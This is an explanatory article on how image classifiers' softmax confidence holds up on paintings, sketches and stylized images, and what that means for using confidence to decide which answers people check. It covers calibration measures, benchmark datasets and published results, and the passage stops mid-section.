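# What paintings, sketches and stylized images show about trusting a classifier's confidence for oversight

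## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and how do paintings and sketches test it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat", "acoustic guitar" or "parachute". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images, usually photographs. The classifier also gives each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that operators commonly read as the chance that the answer is right. Nobody can check every answer by hand, so operators use the confidence to decide which ones to check. A hospital can accept a program's high-confidence diagnoses and send the rest to a doctor, and a website can send its moderators only the uploaded pictures that were classified with low confidence.

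Trusting a classifier's confidence for oversight fails if its wrong answers come with high confidence. Paintings, sketches and stylized photographs are a useful test of this. People recognise a horse in oils or in a few pencil lines, so they seldom dispute the correct answer, but brushstrokes and bare outlines look very different from the photographs in the network's training data. A style shift is a change like this in how objects are depicted, while the classes stay the same.

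### From an image to a confidence

A network passes the image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers in the last layer before the output make up the feature vector. From it the network computes one score for every class, normally a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Scores can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax formula converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With K classes and scores z(1), z(2), …, z(K), the softmax probability of class k is

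p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that largest probability is the confidence. Many papers use the name "maximum softmax probability" for the same thing.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the scores 4 for horse, 2 for dog and 1 for house. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier answers "horse" with confidence 0.84. Adding 10 to all three scores would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling the scores would raise the confidence to 0.98 without changing the answer. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence, divides all scores by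 one fitted number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this leaves accuracy unaffected.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave an ordinary photograph of a cat to ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. The network assigned 71.1% confidence to tabby cat, 17.3% to grey fox and 3.3% to Siamese cat. The other 997 classes shared the remaining 8.3%.

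Because the probabilities for the K classes must add up to 1, a classifier of this kind has no "none of these" option and no way to indicate that a picture is of an unfamiliar sort. Its confidence also can't fall below 1/K, which is about 0.14 with seven classes and 0.001 with a thousand. The formula doesn't compare the picture with the training data, so if a drawing produces one score well above the others, the confidence is high, whatever the reason for the score.

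In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) report that AlexNet, an early image network, labelled a sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop with confidence 0.74. They suspect this happened because the hound's fur resembled the head of a mop. They picked the example to make a point about local patterns, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

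### Calibration and ranking

Checking a classifier's confidence takes a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. If a classifier gives 100 answers at confidence 0.8 and 80 of them are right, its confidence matches its accuracy on those answers. This match is called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration as perfect when, for every value p between 0 and 1, an answer given with confidence p has probability p of being right. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the actual rate of correct answers, and underconfident where its confidence is below that rate.

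In a finite set of images, hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group the answers into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin they compute the mean confidence and the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the confidence. The bars follow the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and stay below it if the classifier is overconfident. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a bin with three images can look as important as one with three thousand.

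Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number and takes the size of the bins into account:

ECE = sum over all bins b of [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf(b) is the mean confidence there. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of five percentage points across bins, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. ECE uses the absolute difference, so it alone cannot distinguish an overconfident classifier from an underconfident one.

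Guo and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. An older five-layer network had a mean confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy. A more accurate network can therefore have less reliable confidence, even on photographs like those it was trained on.

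The probability in the definition is taken over a particular population of images, so a classifier that is well calibrated on photographs may be poorly calibrated on sketches. In their methods for correcting confidence, Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution, which is no longer true when the style shifts.

Even when a classifier is well calibrated, its confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so changing their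 values without changing their order does not affect it.

### One hundred sketches

The measures can diverge widely. In an invented example, a classifier classifies 100 sketches, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.5.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Half of the 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.5, so the mean confidence is 0.70. Only 40 answers are right, so the accuracy is 0.40. The share correct is 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30.

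To compute AUROC, we pair each of the 40 correct answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. In 1,200 of them (30 × 40), the correct answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. In another 1,000 (30 × 20 plus 10 × 40), the two are tied, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. So the classifier is badly overconfident on these sketches, but its confidence still gives some information about which answers are correct.

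Subtracting 0.3 from every confidence puts the upper group at 0.6 with 60% right and the lower group at 0.2 with 20% right, so ECE falls to zero. The ranking hasn't changed, so AUROC is still about 0.71. This kind of correction makes confidence match accuracy without making the classifier any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Three uses in oversight

Operators put confidence to work in different ways, and each way depends on a different property.

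The most familiar use of confidence is to decide whether to accept an individual answer or refer it to a person or another system. The operator sets a threshold and accepts only the answers above it. This is called selective classification, and the share of images whose answers the operator accepts is called coverage. Guo and colleagues give two examples: a diagnosis program that hands control to doctors when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle.

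Suppose an operator chose a threshold of 0.8 because 90% of the answers above it were right on photographs. On the 100 sketches, this threshold accepts 50 answers, a coverage of 50%, and 20 of them are wrong instead of the expected five. The ranking still helps, since the accepted answers are right three times as often as the referred ones, but the threshold no longer gives 90% accuracy. Once 0.3 is subtracted from the confidences, no answer reaches 0.8, and all 100 sketches go to a person. This is safe, but even with the correction, no threshold can accept a batch of sketches that is more than 60% right, because the 50 highest-ranked answers all share one confidence. Deciding whether to accept or refer an answer therefore requires both good ranking and a valid threshold.

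An operator can also use confidence to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images. If confidence is calibrated, its mean over a stream of images equals the share of correct answers. In the example, the estimate would be 70 correct answers out of 100, but the true figure is 40. The estimate depends only on the average confidence, so it can be accurate even if confidence ranks the answers poorly. A classifier that gave each of the 100 sketches a confidence of 0.40 would produce a perfect estimate and an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to accept.

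Mean confidence can also match accuracy by luck. Suppose that 40 of the 50 answers at confidence 0.5 were right, instead of the 10 in the table. Accuracy would then be 0.70, equal to the mean confidence. ECE would still be 0.30, because one group would be overconfident by 0.30 and the other underconfident by 0.30. AUROC would drop to 0.38, so the operator would do better to accept the less confident half.

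A third use of confidence is to warn the operator when the inputs change. The operator records the confidence on ordinary photographs and compares each new batch with that record. Confidence only has to shift when the inputs do; it doesn't have to be calibrated or rank the answers well. If the mean on photographs was 0.85, a batch of sketches at 0.70 stands out clearly. But if the photographs were harder and their mean was also 0.70, with 70% of the answers right, the mean would stay the same when the sketches arrived, and the operator would get no warning that accuracy had fallen by 30 points. There can also be false alarms, because confidence may fall while the answers stay correct, and the operator then asks people to check images that the system was handling well.

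### Why a change of style upsets the numbers

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (here, images), p(x), changes, while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Researchers usually treat style shift as one kind of covariate shift, because a sketch of a dog still counts as a dog however common sketches become. In real collections, though, the mix of classes can change along with the style. For example, a set of paintings may contain more horses and fewer guitars than a set of photographs.

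A classifier can lose its calibration on new kinds of images even when the labelling rule stays the same. On photographs, its answers at confidence 0.9 may be right 90% of the time because most of them concern clear, well-lit objects. On sketches, a different set of images receives confidence 0.9, and the answers for that set may be right at a different rate. A classical remedy for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, but a collection of photographs contains very few pictures that look like pencil drawings.

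People cope with the change from photographs to artworks much better than classifiers do, and researchers were studying this gap well before today's test sets existed. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015) named the task of recognising an object whether it appears in a photograph or an artwork, and reported that no method of the time could cope with it. In *Artistic Object Recognition by Unsupervised Style Adaptation*, Thomas and Kovashka cite earlier work in which person detection got worse as paintings became more abstract, and research on finding the photograph that matches a sketch.

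*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1988 psychology experiment in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs. People can also match the parts of a sketch to the parts of the real object, according to *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023). But people don't always do better than models on altered images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), the best models matched or beat human accuracy on a suite of 17 sets of distorted images, though people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds.

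### How researchers built the test sets

Five image collections recur in studies of style shift. They differ in how many classes they contain, how carefully people checked the pictures, and what a classifier's training data is likely to include.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced PACS (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch) in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. Earlier benchmarks varied the camera or the composition of photographs, and Li and colleagues objected that one could solve such problems by collecting more photographs. That may not work for art, because a given style may not have enough pictures to train on. They kept the seven classes shared by Caltech256 (photographs), Sketchy (photographs and sketches), TU-Berlin (sketches) and Google Images (paintings, cartoons and photographs): dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The dataset has 9,991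 images, which *Fuse and Attend* (2022) breaks down as 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Li and colleagues do not describe checking each picture.

Researchers normally train a classifier on three of the PACS styles and test it on the fourth, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes. A classifier tested on sketches has therefore already trained on paintings and cartoons. Even so, the baseline of Li and colleagues lost an average of 20.2 percentage points of accuracy when tested on an unfamiliar style, about twice the loss on an older benchmark of only photographs.

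DomainNet is much larger. For *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected images of 345 classes in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. For every style except quick drawings, they entered the class and style into image search engines ("aeroplane painting") and downloaded 1.2 million pictures in total. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing unsuitable pictures. Two of them checked each picture and kept it only if both agreed, which left about 423,500. The quick drawings came from the online game "Quick, Draw!", which records each stroke as a series of points. Peng and colleagues joined the points into smooth lines and took 500 drawings per class, or 172,500 in all. That makes about 596,000 images, although a comparison table in the same paper gives the total as 569,010.

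The other three sets use class names from ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which researchers have trained and compared classifiers for more than a decade. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the instructions to its annotators as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A classifier trained only on ImageNet has therefore learned almost entirely from photographs, and the shared class names let researchers test it on the three sets without retraining.

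ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the search to black-and-white pictures and took 100 results per class. They then manually deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes. When fewer than 50 remained for a class, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some errors on this set are counted more than once.

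ImageNet-R, where R stands for renditions, contains 30,000 images from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, using words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk picked out the pictures that showed the class, and graduate students checked the selection again to remove wrong labels and pictures with several labels. The dataset uses only 200 classes because, with all 1,000, annotators would have had to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. ImageNet-Sketch keeps such pairs, and it is doubtful that any person would know the right answer for them.

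ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues added ImageNet-Sketch's line drawings to ImageNet-R after removing mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the "pirate ship" class, which had the wrong pictures. Similar results on the two sets are therefore not fully independent evidence about a classifier. ImageNet-R also uses a broad notion of style, since it includes photographs of real objects such as plush toys and sculptures.

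To check how well these collections separate natural images from renditions, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, inspected 1,000 images from each of the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets they studied. They classified each image by texture, as natural if it had fine, natural surface detail, as a rendition if its surfaces were simplified or flat, and as ambiguous if it was mixed or unclear.

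| Test set (1,000 images each) | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 934 | 16 | 50 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| DomainNet real | 836 | 111 | 53 |
| DomainNet painting | 101 | 795 | 104 |
| DomainNet sketch | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| DomainNet clip art | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| DomainNet infographics | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

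About one in ten of DomainNet's "paintings" looks like a photograph, and about one in nine of its "real" images is a rendition. Photographs among the paintings make a classifier look better on art than it is. For example, a classifier that gets 80% of photographs and 40% of paintings right would score 44% on a "painting" set that is one-tenth photographs.

The training data matter just as much, because a change of style tests a model's confidence only if the style is new to the model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used an automatic sorter to estimate that about 1.2% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, such as paintings and sketches. In LAION-200M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web, the figure was about 14%. Developers use web collections like this to train CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions, so paintings and sketches are often familiar to a CLIP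 model. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one on 57 million natural images only, its accuracy on cleaned art sets was 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on an equally large random sample of the web collection.

Wrong labels also distort the results. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a complete human relabelling of ImageNet's validation photographs and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. This is a particular problem for research on confidence, because a classifier that is confident and right about a mislabelled image is counted as confident and wrong. Anyone who collects a network's most persistent errors to find out why its confidence stayed high will also collect many labelling mistakes.

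### Art by people and art by algorithm

Stylized-ImageNet, the last of the five, consists of altered photographs rather than human drawings. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph by style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the look of another. They took the style for each photograph from a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The photographs kept their labels, and nobody had to find or annotate new pictures.

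Thomas and Kovashka used style transfer to make labelled training cartoons from photographs, and they explain how the method works. An encoder network turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, grids of numbers that show where certain patterns occur in each picture. The program rescales each of the photograph's maps to match the mean and standard deviation of the painting's corresponding map, and a decoder network turns the rescaled maps back into a picture. Rescaling leaves the high and low values in place, so the new picture keeps the photograph's layout and most of its outlines but takes its colours and surface patterns from the painting.

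Stylizing a photograph changes its surface but largely preserves pose, composition and background, which allows a controlled experiment that human art cannot provide. This makes stylized images useful for studying texture bias, the tendency of many networks to classify by surface pattern where people rely on outline. The objects also remain recognisable in principle. A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized images had the correct class among its five best guesses for 79.0% of such images, compared with 16.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet images.

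Painters and sketchers change far more than the surface. They leave things out, exaggerate, pick a typical viewpoint and often drop the background. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* states that "humans draw what they know of an object, not what they see". Artists also normally want the object to be recognisable, whereas an image-altering algorithm may smear a small bird into its surroundings without anyone noticing. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) notes that the machine-altered test sets include many images that even people find extremely hard to identify.

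Results on drawings and other real art do not transfer reliably to algorithmically stylized photographs, or the reverse. Feuer and colleagues class sketches and clip art as natural shifts, and algorithmic stylization as an artificial shift, along with blur, noise and compression. A large CLIP model kept on average 94% of its ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts and 68% under artificial ones. Both averages cover several kinds of change, so style accounts for only part of the difference. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) makes a tighter comparison of 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained. Versions that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on most others, but accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet did not follow this pattern. A training method that helps with drawings may therefore do little for stylized photographs,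 and a finding about confidence on stylized photographs needs a separate check on real art.

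## How far does confidence fall when accuracy falls on paintings and sketches?

A classifier that gets most sketches wrong can still be useful to an operator if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. Checking this requires the accuracy and mean confidence on the same images. Papers often report the accuracy or the expected calibration error (ECE) without the mean confidence, but a short calculation then shows roughly what it must be.

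### Accuracy on photographs and on art

AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 12.0% of the ImageNet-Sketch images right, according to Wang and colleagues. Its five best guesses include the correct class for 24.8% of them. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network published in 2016, does better but still loses most of its accuracy. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) gives its accuracy as 69.8% on ImageNet's photographs, 33.1% on ImageNet-R and 20.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. The paper also reports its accuracy on two sets that algorithms made from ImageNet's validation photographs. ResNet-18 gets 48.2% right on the cartoon version and 20.4% on the drawing version, about 22 and 49 percentage points lower than on the photographs.

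A network that is more accurate on photographs is not always more accurate on art. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-50 scores 80.2% on ImageNet but only 27.3% on ImageNet-R, below the smaller ResNet-18. Some of the drop may come from the scoring. In the original ImageNet-R evaluation, a classifier chooses only among the dataset's 200 classes. *CNS-Bench* lets classifiers choose among all 1,000 on its own benchmark, and may have done so on ImageNet-R too. Removing the other 800 classes can raise accuracy but never lower it, because it rules out many wrong answers and no right ones.

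PACS is an easier test, with seven classes. Wang and colleagues report that an AlexNet trained on three of its styles and tested on the fourth reached 87.7% accuracy on photographs, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54.0% on sketches. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so photographs were not really new to it.

### Turning up the style

Real art collections don't show how accuracy changes as a style gets stronger. Dünkel and colleagues built a test for this with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 kinds of change, they trained a small add-on that makes the picture more like a cartoon, for example, and scaled its effect by a factor from 0 to 2.5. They left the add-on off during the early steps of generation, which largely settle the layout, so the object mostly keeps its shape while its appearance changes.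 Eight of the changes are styles, such as painting, pencil sketch, graffiti and tattoo, and the other six are weather conditions, such as snow and fog.

The table shows accuracy averaged over all 14 changes. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network, and DINOv2 learned its features from images without labels.

| Model (year of the design) | Strength 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
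| ResNet-50 (2016) | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP, large (2021) | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| ConvNeXt, base (2022) | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DINOv2, large (2023) | 92% | 91% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

The CLIP and DINOv2 models lose five or six points, while ResNet-50 loses 19. The comparison may slightly favor the CLIP and DINOv2 models. Dünkel and colleagues used a filter based on CLIP and DINOv2 features to remove pictures that no longer showed the right object, so images that confuse those two models were more likely to be removed. People who checked 300 of the remaining images found only three that didn't show the class.

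Accuracy barely falls at low strengths, partly because the change is often hard to see. Viewers could clearly identify it in only 24% of images at strength 1, compared with 84% at strength 2.5. Even at full strength, ResNet-50 loses far less than the 53-point gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R. Real renditions also alter shape and perspective, and the average in the table includes weather. Still, the generated pictures have something in common with real art. When Dünkel and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of generated and ImageNet pictures, its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by two points.

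Averages also hide sudden failures. As snow gets heavier, classifiers fail on gradually more images. With the cartoon style, most failures begin at around strength 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may switch to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. For the painting style, ConvNeXt fails abruptly at about the same strength, while the vision transformer DeiT-3 fails gradually. Confidence would have to drop just as abruptly to remain calibrated. Dünkel and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so their results don't show whether it does.

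### From calibration error to mean confidence

The difference between a classifier's mean confidence and its accuracy can't be larger than its ECE, and it is smaller when overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel out. If every bin is overconfident, nothing cancels, and

mean confidence = accuracy + ECE

Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier of this kind with an ECE of 30% can have an accuracy of at most 70%.

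Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, measured ECE on PACS for three networks without any correction. They too left one style out of training at a time, and averaged results over ten runs.

| Style left out of training | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 33.1% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Cartoons | 25.1% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| Sketches | 23.1% | 23.6% | 19.2% |
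| Photographs | 22.3% | 9.8% | 16.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches is almost as badly calibrated on photographs as one trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons is on sketches. Photographs are not abstract or incomplete, so the likely trouble is that the network had not learned from pictures of this kind. An operator should therefore expect the same problem with any unfamiliar style, artistic or not. However, all three networks have their lowest error on photographs, and DenseNet-121's is less than half its error on sketches, so art may add some difficulty of its own. Photographs would also have been partly familiar if the networks started from ImageNet weights, as AlexNet did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

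There is some reason to doubt that they did. If the ResNet-50 is overconfident in every bin, its ECE of 22.3% means that its accuracy on photographs is at most 77.7%, ten points below that of the much older AlexNet. Perhaps it learned only from the roughly 8,300 PACS pictures in the other three styles, which are very few for a network of this size. In that case, the high errors may be due as much to weak training as to the change of style.

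The ECE on the familiar styles would help show how much of the calibration error the new style caused. Dong and colleagues report 3.84% for the ResNet-50, which would mean that the new style caused nearly all of it. However, they report the same figure, with the same spread across runs, for a network corrected with labelled photographs. One of the two may be a copying mistake, so the 3.84% is weak evidence.

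### Confidence that hardly falls

The most extreme figures come from ImageNet-Sketch. Dong and colleagues tested three ImageNet-trained networks on the sketches and found an ECE of 55.8% for ViT-L (a large vision transformer), 64.3% for ResNet-152 and 69.1% for DenseNet-161.

If DenseNet-161 is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on the sketches is about 69 points above its accuracy, so its accuracy is at most 30.9%. Dong and colleagues report how much their correction changed the accuracy, but not the accuracy itself. If the accuracy were 20%, about the same as ResNet-18's, the mean confidence would be 89%. If it were only 12%, the same as AlexNet's, the mean confidence would be 81%. Even then, the mean confidence would have fallen by at most 19 points from photographs to sketches, because it can't have been higher than 100% on photographs.

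This is close to the worst case for an operator who accepts answers above a confidence threshold. Suppose again that accuracy on sketches is 20% and mean confidence is 89%, and that the threshold is 80%. At least 45% of the answers must then be above the threshold, or the mean would be below 89%. Since only 20% of all answers are right, more than half of the accepted answers are wrong, even if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

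### Confidence that falls about half as far

Other networks do much better on the same sketches. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, tested four networks with the ready-made weights that come with PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The table compares their uncorrected results with those of Dong and colleagues.

| Measured by | Network | ECE on ImageNet-Sketch | ECE on ImageNet-R |
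|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ViT-L | 55.8% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 64.3% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | DenseNet-161 | 69.1% | – |
| Kim and Kwon | ResNet-18 | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Kim and Kwon | VGG-16 | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| Kim and Kwon | DenseNet-201 | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| Kim and Kwon | Wide ResNet | 30.6% | 28.9% |

DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 have closely related designs, but one's ECE is about two and a half times the other's. Both were tested on the same sketches, so the most likely reason is the training. Dong and colleagues trained their own networks for 100 passes through the data, using the Adam optimizer at a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and cross-entropy as the only objective. Cross-entropy rewards a network for pushing the probability of the correct class closer to 1 even after it gives the right answer, so long training can raise confidence without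 improving accuracy. Neither paper isolates the cause, and confirming this explanation would take an experiment that varied only the training. An operator can infer little about a network's calibration on art from its name.

ResNet-18's mean confidence can be estimated because the model appears both here and among the accuracy figures. On ImageNet-Sketch, its accuracy is 20.2% and its ECE is 21.9%. If the two papers used the same weights, its mean confidence on the sketches is at most 42%, and exactly that if every bin is overconfident. On photographs, its accuracy is 69.8%, and Kim and Kwon found an average ECE of 7.3% over a mixture of clean and corrupted ones, so its mean confidence on clean photographs is probably within about seven points of 70%. From photographs to sketches, accuracy therefore falls by 50 points and confidence by somewhere between 20 and 35, roughly half as much.

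The fall in mean confidence from about 70% to 42% is still large enough to alert an operator that something has changed. But an operator who took the 42% as an estimate of accuracy would expect twice as many correct answers as there are.

In Kim and Kwon's results, DenseNet-201 has an ECE of about 27% on ImageNet-R and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 7.0% on average over clean photographs and photographs with blur, noise and similar damage. Its ECE is 36.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. So calibration is much worse on art than on photographs with ordinary damage, but not as bad as on photographs selected to fool a network.

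Two papers can report different ECEs for the same network and the same ImageNet-R pictures, because the choice between 200 and 1,000 classes affects confidence as well as accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* keeps only the scores of the 200 classes before computing either. Suppose a network gives a drawing of a cat a probability of 0.5 for a class outside the 200, 0.3 for the correct cat class and 0.1 for the rest of the 200 together. With all 1,000 classes, its prediction is wrong, with confidence 0.5. With only the 200, the probability of the cat class becomes 0.3 / 0.4, so the prediction is right, with confidence 0.75. Removing classes can also lower confidence, if the remaining probability is spread thinly across the 200.

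A few of the confident errors are also debatable. Wang and colleagues describe an ImageNet-Sketch picture labeled "red wine" that AlexNet called a goblet with confidence 0.74, and the picture does contain part of a goblet. A cartoon that a classifier labels "comic book" is a similar case. Counting such answers as errors makes overconfidence look worse than it is, but this could hardly explain gaps of 20 to 70 points.

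### Differences between styles

A single ECE for ImageNet-R also averages over 15 kinds of rendition. *Beyond calibration* (2022) compares them and finds that networks do better than average on "deviant art", "sketch" and "art", and worse than average on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos. How much a style differs from photography is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is. Networks do better on sketches, which have no colour and little texture, than on embroidery, which may have plenty of both, although its texture is that of thread rather than of the object shown.

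These differences matter for confidence because underconfidence on one style can cancel overconfidence on another. In an invented example, a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.6 to each of 100 sketches and 100 tattoos. It gets 75 of the sketches and 45 of the tattoos right. Its accuracy over all 200 pictures is 60%, so its ECE is zero, yet it is underconfident on sketches by 15 points and overconfident on tattoos by 15. An operator who checked calibration only on the mixed set would overestimate accuracy by about 15 points if the next batch contained only tattoos.

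*Beyond calibration* uses the term grouping loss for variation in how likely the answer is to be right among images with the same confidence. Most of the networks tested on ImageNet-R had a strong grouping loss, especially the most accurate ones. The estimate compares regions of the network's feature space rather than styles, so it would reflect differences between styles only if each style tends to occupy its own region. That is plausible, but the grouping loss alone does not prove it.

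### Can confidence fall as much as accuracy?

In principle it can. Dong and colleagues prove that a covariate shift need not damage calibration, and they give the exact condition. Among all images that receive a particular confidence, the share of correct answers is the average chance of being right over those images:

P(correct | confidence c) = average of P(correct | image) over images with confidence c

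Covariate shift changes only the mix of images at each confidence level, so a classifier stays calibrated if, at every level, its average chance of being correct is the same on the new images as on the old ones. This condition nearly restates what it guarantees, but it shows that confidence can remain valid on sketches that don't resemble photographs.

Their example replaces the image with a single number x. The true probability of class 1 is 1 − 0.5|x|, and the classifier estimates it as 1 − 0.25x². In the training data x clusters around −0.5, and in the new data around +0.5. At both x = −1 and x = 1, the classifier's confidence in class 1 is 0.75 but the true probability is 0.5, so at this confidence level it is overconfident by 0.25 both before and after the shift. Both formulas give the same value for x and −x, so the shift does not change the gap between confidence and true probability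 at any confidence level.

The older networks tested on sketches clearly don't meet this condition. Some newer ones come closer on difficult photographs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin). On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs for the ImageNet classes, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. On the much harder ImageNet-A, calibration became far worse for the older networks and stayed about the same for the newer ones.

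The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs, so their ECE shrank as accuracy dropped towards their confidence. ECE can therefore fall even when confidence falls less than accuracy. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, slightly in the newer networks and more strongly in the older ones. When Hekler and colleagues increased the strength of blur, noise and other damage in five steps, the ECE of the older networks rose at every step, while that of the newer ones fell. None of these test sets contains paintings or sketches, so they can't show whether the newer networks' initial underconfidence would offset the much larger loss of accuracy on art.

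## Why are some models overconfident on art and others underconfident?

Most of the networks described so far were overconfident on unfamiliar styles, some by more than 50 percentage points. But Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found two networks that were slightly underconfident on ImageNet-R. Two CLIP models were overconfident on the same pictures, even though they classified more of them correctly than the other two did. So neither a difficult style nor low accuracy can fully explain overconfidence.

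Few studies help explain the difference. Most research on calibration under shift uses photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out.

### Two designs, each trained in two ways

ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. They are about the same size, with 89 million and 87 million adjustable numbers. Vishniakov and colleagues used two ready-made versions of each.

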